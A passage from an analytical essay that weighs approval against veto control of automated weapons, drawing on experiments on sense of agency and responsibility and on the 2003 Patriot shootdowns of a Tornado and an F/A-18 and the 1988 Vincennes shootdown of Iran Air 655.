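The time estimates call for caution for two reasons. First, the gap that Didion and colleagues used for the final outcome began with the computer's voice rather than the participant's key press, so they did not test whether the key press and the ghost's movement seemed closer together than they were. Second, they used regression to adjust the estimates for the length of each gap, and the errors left over from such an adjustment normally average zero across all trials. If the errors for one gap average below zero, those for another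 must average above it. Weaker binding for the outcome than for the computer's response is therefore a safer conclusion than no binding for the outcome. They report that the unadjusted errors showed a similar pattern.

*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. An officer who commands a human gunner may therefore also feel less agency. If so, part of the moral buffer attributed to machines may come from delegation of any kind.

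The autopilot and ghost experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the two measures track the same thing. The measures rose and fell together in the autopilot experiment, but choosing the ghost's direction changed only the ratings. Felt accountability is probably closer to what the ratings measure, because an operator who thinks about having to answer for a death is making a judgement, not just feeling in control.

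### When the machine leaves one option

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues comes closer to measuring felt accountability, because they asked participants about responsibility for something going wrong. Each of the 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone in flight. When the drone got into trouble, such as bad weather, a sound signalled that the participant now had control. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

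The software greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. It left the correct action available in each of the first nine situations. The crash in the tenth was unavoidable, so everyone had at least one failure to judge.

Only the participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The experiment on freedom of choice described in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* found a more gradual pattern, in which people's sense of agency was strongest with the most alternatives, intermediate with fewer, and weakest with only one.

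The single-option group was also the fastest and the most accurate, which seems to count against a simple version of premise 4, that people who feel less responsible do worse. But this group had little chance to make mistakes, because in nine situations the software offered them only the right answer. Someone who clicked without looking would have scored as well as someone who studied the instruments. The result does not show how the group would have performed if the software had sometimes offered only a wrong action.

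Some of the difference in responsibility ratings could come from participants' earlier accuracy rather than from the number of buttons. Participants who had chosen among several actions had probably crashed drones through their own mistakes, and may have had those in mind when they rated their responsibility. Those with one option had seen it succeed repeatedly until the software left them with an action that failed.

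Participants rarely rejected every action. The results list 22 such rejections in the one-option group and 11, 6 and 11 in the groups with two, four and six options, a total of 50. The discussion reports 44 out of 2,800 decisions, but 274 people making ten decisions each would have made 2,740. On any of these figures, participants rejected all the actions less than 2 per cent of the time overall, and about 3 per cent of the time when they had only one option.

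Faas and colleagues call rejection a "pseudo-choice", because rejecting every action could not get the drone out of trouble. The single option therefore resembled approval only in form. The experiment tests the loss of meaningful choice, not the difference between approval and veto.

How far the result applies to weapons depends on what refusing to fire achieves. When the track might be an airliner, withholding approval can save everyone on board, so the operator has two real choices and may feel as responsible as the participants who had two actions. During a missile raid, an operator who believes that withholding approval will get the crew killed is more like the participants who had only one action. Approval could then feel like a formality in exactly the engagements where armies most want a veto mode.

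The drone experiment is therefore evidence against assuming that requiring an operator's approval is safe and that giving the operator only a veto is worse. A well-designed veto might even give the operator a more meaningful choice, for example if the display showed evidence and the operator had enough time to act on it, but no group in the experiment worked that way.

### Crediting the machine

In all these experiments, people felt less involved when the machine took over. According to Premise 3, the machine also receives the credit. This idea comes partly from what Sarter and Woods called perceived animacy, the impression that a system with high authority and little feedback is an agent with a will of its own.

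A veto mode gives the software authority to act, but how much feedback the operator gets depends on the display. A countdown beside a track warns the operator that the weapon is about to fire, but may not show why the software classified the track as hostile. Approval screens often leave out the reason too. If automation seems animate mainly because its feedback is poor, a veto mode that explained its classifications could seem less like an agent than an approval mode that only displayed "hostile".

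Cummings suggests that social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when working in a group, could also lead people to give credit to the machine. She thinks people may treat the computer as another member of the group and offload responsibility onto it, but says this possibility needs research. Social loafing alone would not explain a difference between the two modes, since the group consists of one person and one computer in both.

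The interviews by Friedman and Millett are weak evidence for premise 3. The 29 students discussed delegating decisions to computers, but none of them had just let a computer make a harmful decision. Someone who holds a computer partly responsible for an error can also hold people responsible.

An advantage of the drone experiment is that participants gave their ratings just after seeing a crash. The single-option group rated its own responsibility lower, but ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups, and the evidence on the system's responsibility is inconsistent. If participants had shifted their responsibility onto the system, ratings of the system's responsibility should clearly have risen as ratings of their own fell. It is at least as plausible that they assigned less responsibility overall.

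Faas and colleagues go further. Participants rated the system as responsible as its developer, so the researchers infer that people treated it as a moral agent. They also infer that overseers who do so may wrongly assume the system has weighed the moral considerations for them. They cite a 2025 study by Salatino and others as evidence that an AI's behaviour already heavily influences people's decisions in morally challenging situations.

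An operator who assumed that the software had considered the risk to an airliner would have less reason to consider it too, which would connect premise 3 to the loss of scrutiny in premise 4. But the ratings only weakly support this inference. People can agree that the system "was responsible for the crash" just as they can say that ice on a road was responsible for an accident, without thinking of the ice as an agent or excusing the driver.

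### Measuring the human share

An operator who says that the machine made the decision may be accurately describing what happened, not making an excuse. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure of the operator's contribution that doesn't rely on the operator's own account. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose one in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* and apply it to weapons.

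They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a weapon always fires, there is no uncertainty about what it will do and the entropy is 0. If it fires half the time, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two possible outcomes can have. In general,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each outcome. Let Y be the software's classification of a track and X the human's decision to engage or abort. The human's responsibility is then

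Resp(Z) = H(X/Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X),

where Z is what the weapon finally does. H(X/Y) is the uncertainty about the human's decision that remains once the software's classification is known, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The result is a number from 0 to 1. It is 0 if anyone who knew the software's classification could predict the outcome exactly, and 1 if the classification gave no help at all in predicting it. (The pair's later paper on the measure misprints the numerator of the last expression as H(X,Y) − H(X).)

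If the software labels 100 tracks hostile and 100 harmless, an operator who always follows it lets the weapon fire at every track labelled hostile and none labelled harmless. H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y) are then each 1 bit, so the operator's responsibility is (1 − 1)/1, or 0. The result is the same whether the operator pressed "approve" 100 times or let the weapon fire 100 times by not vetoing.

The table applies the formula to the operators in the earlier hundred-track example, who examined 60 and recognised 3 mistakes. It assumes that they leave the 100 harmless-looking tracks alone.

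| Operator | Shots fired | Shots withheld or vetoed | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto | 97 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Approval, unexamined tracks approved by reflex | 97 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Approval, unexamined tracks left unapproved | 57 | 43 | 0.57 |

The strict approver scores almost six times as high as the veto operator, although both examined the same tracks and recognised the same mistakes. Most of the difference comes from the 40 tracks that the strict approver never looked at, because the weapon also departs from the software's recommendation when the strict approver doesn't look. An operator who ignored the display and tossed a coin for every track would score 1. The formula therefore measures how far the outcome departs from the machine's classification, not how much care the person took.

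The measure also gives a score of 0 to any operator who never uses the veto, whether they checked each track carefully and found the software right every time or were asleep. That is defensible for causal contribution, since the weapon would have done the same without either operator. The score would be a poor guide to blame, but Douer and Meyer offer it only as a measure of causal responsibility.

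Their analysis of weapons assumes a rational operator who makes a decision about every track. They conclude that, under this assumption and ignoring timing, human in the loop and human on the loop can give the same level of responsibility, because the same flow of information describes both. The only remaining difference is whether the chosen action requires a button press. The assumption fails for the strict approver in the table, who makes no decision about 40 of the tracks and therefore contributes far more under approval than under a veto.

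The operator's share of responsibility also depends on the machine's sensitivity, meaning how well it can tell targets from other objects. In one numerical example, where one object in five is a target, a rational operator's responsibility drops below 20 per cent once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, and is close to 0 once it is more than triple. An operator of very good software who says "the machine decided" may therefore be right, in either mode.

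### Contribution compared with feeling

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, then tested whether people's sense of responsibility matches their share of it. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it was an intact item or a defective one, which tended to be longer. A computer aid showed a red light for "defective" or a green one for "intact". The student then clicked "accept" or "reject" and immediately learned whether the choice was correct.

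The two kinds of rectangle were hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the other half. Every student worked with both a weak aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. The researchers used the entropy formula to calculate each student's measured share from the student's choices. They also calculated the share that a perfectly rational person would have had. To measure felt contribution, they asked three questions about how far the student had relied on the aid and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

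| Student's task | Aid | Rational share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four combinations rank in the same order in the last two columns. People who contributed less also felt they had contributed less, so on this evidence the feeling is fairly accurate. If the same is true of weapon operators, a weaker sense of responsibility may reflect a real loss of influence. Making them feel more responsible without giving them more influence would then make their feelings less accurate.

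The largest gap between rational and measured shares appeared when students doing the hard task used the strong aid. They should have followed it nearly all the time, but they overrode it so often that they did worse than the aid would have done alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students' overconfidence in their own ability. These students felt they contributed the least, yet they interfered too much, so feeling that one contributes little evidently does not necessarily make a person passive.

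The students' sense of their contribution depended less on what they had actually contributed than on how good they thought the aid was. This finding fits premise 3, but it is weaker evidence than the table because it comes from a statistical analysis of how the ratings were related, not from separately manipulating people's opinion of the aid. If two operators intervened equally often, the one who thought more highly of the software might still feel less involved. An army that praised its software to reassure its crews could therefore weaken their sense of having made the decision.

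A second experiment varied the aid's caution but not its sensitivity. Thirty students did the hard task with two strong aids. One was set to avoid missing defects, so it showed a red light for 65 per cent of the intact items, and only about half its red lights were right. The students' measured share was 85 per cent with this cautious aid and 43 per cent with the other, and their felt contribution was 4.2 compared with 2.3. They also rated the cautious aid as much less able, although it could tell defective and intact items apart equally well.

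Air-defence software may be set in the same way, so that it misses fewer missiles but mislabels more aircraft. The second experiment suggests that operators who saw many false alarms would rely on such software less and feel that more of the decision was theirs. However, the students saw "correct" or "incorrect" after every trial and had 50 practice trials with each aid. An operator gets far less feedback about whether the software labelled objects correctly, and so may keep trusting it.

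The three questions concern contribution, and people can think they contributed little while still believing that they must answer for the result. In both experiments, students also rated their agreement that "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using the aid, which is closer to a measure of accountability. Average agreement ranged from 4.0 to 5.9 across groups on the seven-point scale, so no group on average rejected the statement, even with the strongest aid. This is evidence against the idea that people hand all responsibility to a capable machine. However, agreement fell as the aid improved, and the statement was about a human in general, not the student who was answering.

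Every student had to click for every item, so the experiments are closer to approval than to a veto. The same set-up could compare the two directly, with identical rectangles, aid and time limits. For one group, the factory would discard an item with a red light only if the student clicked "reject". For the other, it would discard the item after a few seconds unless the student clicked "accept". The entropy formula would show whether the default changed how much the students contributed. If it didn't, and the second group still felt less responsible, the default alone would account for the difference, as premise 2 requires.

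## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot missile system can operate by approval or by veto, two arrangements that the experiments never compared directly. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threatening tracks, but it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires at any track that meets its criteria unless an operator halts the engagement. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode moves the system from level 5 to level 6. In either mode, the crew can also abort an interceptor in flight.

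Two people in a van run a battery's engagements. A tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile, according to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT. The crew also has a separate setting for identification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a manual setting, in which an operator works out whether a track is friendly or hostile, and an automatic one, in which the software does. A crew in semi-automatic mode may therefore approve a shot at a target that only the computer has identified.

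During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Cummings treats both losses as failures of management by exception. Published accounts support that description better for the F/A-18 than for the Tornado.

### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on the author's more than 35 years of contact with the Patriot system, most of them as a US Army psychologist. Hawley asked one of the contractor's engineers where the rules behind the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said his colleagues had adapted them from Safeguard, the first operational American ballistic missile defense system, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s and then gave up under an arms treaty.

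Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone authorized it to start, the computer ran the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable because people would accept very high risks in a nuclear war. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace where objects are harder to identify, and the same rules were too "brittle" for it, meaning that they handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement in progress.

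When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 on gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, but these engagements were too fast and complex for a person to approve. Crews therefore switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down.

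The Army came home more confident in the system than its record justified. The Army and the manufacturer claimed success rates of up to 80 per cent, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* notes that congressional auditors later found that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against routine use of the automatic mode, but by his account he had no success with it. The Army Research Laboratory published a version only in 2005, as the primer on automation for air-defence commanders. By 2002, according to CSET, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

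### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 23.48 GMT on 22 March (02.48 on 23 March in Kuwait), it had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

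The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so the crew had reason to think it was aimed at their battery. They interrogated the track electronically to see whether it was friendly and got no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The interceptor killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, instantly.

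The Patriot software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because the aircraft met its broad criteria, which programmers had based on the many such missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing reply had two causes. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a signal to an aircraft, whose equipment answers with a code. All coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery could interrogate in Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The board believed that this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably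 have prevented a Mode 1 reply too.

The crew's check was also less independent than it looked. Patriot's software uses the lack of an IFF reply as one criterion for classifying a track as a hostile missile. When the crew interrogated the track and got no reply, they were partly confirming the classification with evidence the software had already used.

Headquarters might have provided other evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery, and had no data link showing the wider airspace. The board thought that with such a link the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. McCarthy (2013) points out in a master's thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the battery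 relied on Mode 4 alone to identify the aircraft.

### How long they had, and whether they fired

Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. The RAF board put it at about a minute, and The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) gave 60 seconds. Cummings, citing a 2003 document from the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but she does not say which shootdown she means. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds for the Tornado.

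The figures may measure different intervals. The crew could have had a minute between the missile symbol appearing and the last moment for an intercept, but only ten seconds for the final decision once the system was ready to fire. Bertuccelli's slides give a Patriot crew 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target, which covers both figures. But neither the board nor Hawley defines when the interval began and ended. ARI's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, the work of an advocacy group, describes it as less than ten seconds from detection to impact, which would leave hardly any time for the interceptor to fly, let alone for the crew to interrogate the track.

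For the Tornado, the board's figure of one minute is better supported than Hawley's ten seconds. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from British and American personnel, and it shared information with the parallel US Army investigation. Hawley's team also read inquiry documents, so his figure has some basis too. The difference affects what could reasonably have been expected of the crew. The board concluded that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. With a minute, the crew could have waited for some of that time, whereas ten seconds would have allowed them to do little more than read the track's label.

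Accounts also conflict on whether the crew launched the missile or failed to stop it. The Ministry of Defence summary states that they "launched the missile" and refers to a delay in firing, which implies that they controlled the timing. US Central Command, which ran the war, likewise concluded that they had fired "in perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). CSET adds that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement, but it does not specify which incidents.

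Cummings, however, refers to a veto, and Bertuccelli notes that people believed the shootdowns had happened in automatic mode. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this referred to its missing communications equipment. An autonomous battery works without its headquarters, and its crew may still approve every shot. Readers could easily take the phrase to mean that the weapon fired itself.

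Hawley writes that the units involved in the F/A-18 loss were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a crew could leave ballistic missiles to the computer and authorise shots at other targets by hand. If the Tornado battery was set up this way, its crew would have approved the shot, because the software had labelled the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one. This is a guess, but it would reconcile most of the accounts.

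On balance, the evidence favours a deliberate launch. If the launch was deliberate, the Tornado shootdown is a case of management by consent, in which the operators had a real decision to make and still followed the system's label, so it doesn't show how a veto role affects people. Even if the battery was in automatic mode, the case would show only that a veto had failed, not that requiring approval would have prevented the shootdown.

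### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement. Standby in effect restored approval, since a battery would no longer fire if its crew did nothing.

On 2 April two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk passed near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were defending the Army's 3rd Infantry Division. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004)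 quotes Central Command's finding that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the launchers prepared in case he decided to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the software had a target. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. As soon as a launcher became ready, the system engaged. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the interceptors launch and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft within seconds.

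The Washington Post describes the order differently, as an instruction to launch two missiles. NBC News, which quotes the same Central Command summary more closely, reports that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors launched, and that someone had violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. This fits Hawley's account, in which the order changed the launchers' status and the launch resulted from the mode they were in.

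There is also some doubt about what the radars detected. Central Command said that the batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile, and Hawley described the loss that way in 2007. Ten years later he wrote that electromagnetic interference had produced a false track where there was no missile. In this account, the interceptor's own seeker switched on near the expected target, found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 nearby. If this account is right, the crews would have had to doubt that the track was real to prevent the shot, since there was no aircraft behind it to recognise.

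The director's order released the weapon, but he did not understand it as a decision to fire. The case is hard to fit into premise 1, that an operator's usual contribution under a veto is silence, because the director gave an order and the battery carried it out. Yet if Hawley is right, nobody intended these actions as a decision to shoot at the track. An operator who presses "approve" at least knows what the button is for, whereas the meaning of the launcher setting depended on a mode that someone else had selected at another console.

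The pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator made a similar mistake when they consented and the automation then did more than they expected, but the director had not meant to consent at all. His words changed the system's default from holding fire to firing. He did not know this, so he could not use the veto window. There is no need to suppose that he had distanced himself morally from the shot, because he did not think he was taking one.

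Foot's account of doing and allowing harm has the same difficulty with this order as with pressing "approve", because both remove an obstacle to a launch. The main fact is that the director misunderstood his own controls, which neither category describes.

The Army later replaced the improvised use of standby with a purpose-built control. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes this control, called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It makes preparing to fire and agreeing to fire separate steps, which the order of 2 April had combined.

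### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Counting the two aircraft, American units made 11 engagements, of which 2, or 18 per cent, were against friendly forces.

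Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace, which the board put at roughly 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Around 60 Patriot fire units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur at some point. The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries often lacked information from other air-defence systems.

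This ratio affects what share of alarms are false. Suppose Patriot's software recognises all nine real missiles and misreads 1 sortie in 10,000 as a missile. Of its roughly 13 alarms, 9 would be true and about 4 false (41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1). The table shows the result for other error rates. Its last column uses the trade-off from the hundred-track example to show how many real missiles a battery would miss for each wrong shot it avoided, if its crew withheld approval from alarms they had not examined.

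| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Missiles missed per wrong shot avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% | 22 |

An operator in this example who never questioned an alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time, even though the software is right about 9,999 sorties in 10,000. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same software would have produced the same four false alarms, but they would have made up less than half a per cent of all alarms.

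The Patriot's real error rate is unknown. Two wrong shots in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,000, but this leaves out any other false tracks that crews saw and rejected. Riggs (2004), a television reporter who spent the war with a Patriot battery, found evidence that the radars had misidentified friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board drew much the same lesson from the figures. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought that a heavy missile attack would require such a design, but that the design was poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

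Tighter control can make a defence too slow to use. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so the restriction let none through.

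Human control of the trigger does not always prevent friendly fire either, as a third incident in the war showed. An American F-16 pilot, believing that a radar had targeted his aircraft, fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

### Undisciplined automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where the two incidents were almost inevitable, rather than get another step-by-step account of them.

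Hawley's team spent several months reading inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. Hawley presents their findings as a chain of causes that begins with "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without due regard for how people will then perform. Operators get the tasks the machine can't handle. In Patriot's case, hardly anyone had worked out what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

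Two further factors made this worse. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and crews learned little about it. The Army's board of inquiry also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". After the apparent success against Scuds in 1991, air-defence units developed a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question.

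Training reinforced the culture. Crews practised fixed drills and passed tests on them, so they thought they were ready for combat. The Army board wrote that Patriot was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and battalion command centres. Together, these problems led to automation bias, with crews monitoring poorly and doing what the machine recommended.

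The RAF board's findings on the Tornado match much of this model. The board also reported training to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Hawley had given his own warning in a 1992 paper, and a warrant officer on the investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Similar errors recurred when the Army tested improved software after the war, which suggests that the causes went beyond two unlucky crews.

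The model is less good at explaining why these two engagements went wrong and others did not. Hawley's team worked backwards from two disasters, but the same culture and training lay behind the nine successful engagements. Hawley accepts that human-factors researchers can predict the kinds of error much better than their timing or number. The model also does not rank its causes, so it leaves open whether better training would have saved the Tornado if the battery had still lacked its data link.

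Hawley remarks that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. This may be the most useful part of his analysis for comparing approval with veto. Such a crew is like the operator in the hundred-track example who approves by reflex. On this view, the Army's inadequate training had removed most of the difference between the two modes before anyone selected one.

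Hawley also writes in the Armed Forces Journal that crews with automation bias cede "control responsibility" to the machine. He is describing who controlled the engagement, although the phrase resembles premise 3, that people credit the machine with the decision. His evidence concerns trust, vigilance and skill, and the model explains the shootdowns without reference to how answerable the operators felt.

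### What the inquiries blamed

The verdicts on the two shootdowns differ sharply, partly because the investigators judged different people for different things. For the Tornado, the RAF board listed eight contributory factors, from the classification criteria to the instructions for aircrew, and stated that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement. McCarthy writes that the board "found no fault" with the soldiers, which is a fair reading of the published summary, though the summary does not use those words. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. Central Command found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

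A British coroner was harsher, ruling in October 2006 that the navigator's death had been "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'* reports that he blamed "glaring failures" that led the battery to label the Tornado as a missile. His ruling is compatible with the RAF board's findings, because even if the battery's crew did what the Army had taught them, many people could have prevented the deaths by loading a code, narrowing the criteria or routing the aircraft differently.

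After the F/A-18 loss, a US Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director. According to Hawley, the board faulted the director for not terminating the engagement after the launch, when it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the finding a case of hindsight bias, since the evidence looked clear only to people who knew the outcome. In December 2004 a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. The pilot's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

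The Army board proposed punishing the director for failing to use a veto in the last seconds of the interceptor's flight, rather than punishing anyone for the order that released the missiles. The experiments on omission bias might have suggested more leniency, but stopping wrong engagements was part of the director's job. The recommendation shows that a veto need not shield an operator from being held accountable, though one case proves little about inquiries in general. It also raises the separate problem of blaming people for outcomes they could barely control.

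### What the crews may have felt

None of these accounts records whether the operators felt responsible, at launch or afterwards. The RAF board had statements from the American witnesses, but its published summary deals with what they saw and did. Hawley comes closest when he says he has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had hit the F/A-18, but this is his own opinion, and it concerns what they knew rather than whether they felt responsible.

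Misplaced trust, poor training and weak monitoring are well documented in the shootdowns, and together they are enough to explain why the crews accepted false tracks. Operators who felt fully answerable for every shot could have made the same errors with the same display and drills, so the shootdowns alone do not show that a moral buffer was at work.

A more basic difficulty is that these crews thought they were shooting at missiles, which have nobody on board. As far as they knew, there was no victim to feel distant from, and the people at risk were themselves and the soldiers they were defending. If a moral buffer affected them, it must have acted earlier and less directly, by weakening their sense of responsibility for finding out whether the missile was real. The crew that shot down the Tornado did interrogate the track before firing, so they had not given up checking altogether.

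Fear and a sense of duty would also have pushed the crews to fire. Bertuccelli writes that failing to launch could mean thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would mean fewer than ten. A crew who reasoned this way might fire at a doubtful track because they felt responsible for the people they were protecting.

The decision to put launchers on standby after the first mistaken shootdown is some evidence that the automatic mode had not dulled everyone's sense of responsibility. The units accepted slower reactions so that a person could check again before the computer fired. Commanders made this choice, rather than the operators at the consoles. They may have acted out of conscience or from fear of an inquiry, but in either case they did not regard the shootdown as solely the machine's responsibility.

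## Other air-defence weapons and shootdowns that test the claim

On 3 July 1988, in the Persian Gulf, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an airliner, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at a warplane, so they had reason to expect that the shot would kill someone, unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who thought they were firing at missiles. The captain had authorised the shot, so this was management by consent.

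### A captain's approval

In his first public account, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US military officer, said the Iranian Airbus was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the usual air corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, found that it had been climbing at between 400 and 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times reported both accounts in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

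The ship's equipment had recorded much of the correct information. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, every console showed the aircraft transmitting Mode III, an identification code that civilian and military aircraft both use. Crew members remembered seeing Mode II, a military code, but no console had shown it. Cummings writes that investigators found nothing wrong with the software or hardware, and blames the display, which didn't show how fast a target's altitude was changing. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, operators had to subtract altitudes read at different times, either in their heads, on paper or on a calculator.

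Automation bias doesn't explain this error well, because the crew would have been right to accept the machine's data. The idea that people credit the machine with the decision (premise 3) doesn't explain it well either, because the belief that the aircraft was diving came from the crew.

The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes, so the captain had less time than that to decide, though probably far more than ten seconds. The crew radioed the aircraft four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one. Snopes reports that they took the lack of an answer as a sign of aggression. They did not try the air traffic control frequency, where a civilian crew would have been most likely to respond. Requiring approval gave them time to check, but they chose a check that an innocent aircraft could easily fail.

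The captain had made an explicit decision, so it was easy to say who had authorised the shot, but this did not lead to a clearer finding of fault than in the Patriot cases. Fogarty declined to blame the captain or crew. In correspondence published with the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Defense Secretary gave an instruction to withdraw an administrative censure. Fifteen years later, Central Command likewise disciplined nobody over the Patriot shootdowns. These verdicts concern the accountability that others assign, and a captain whom investigators have cleared may still feel answerable for 290 deaths.

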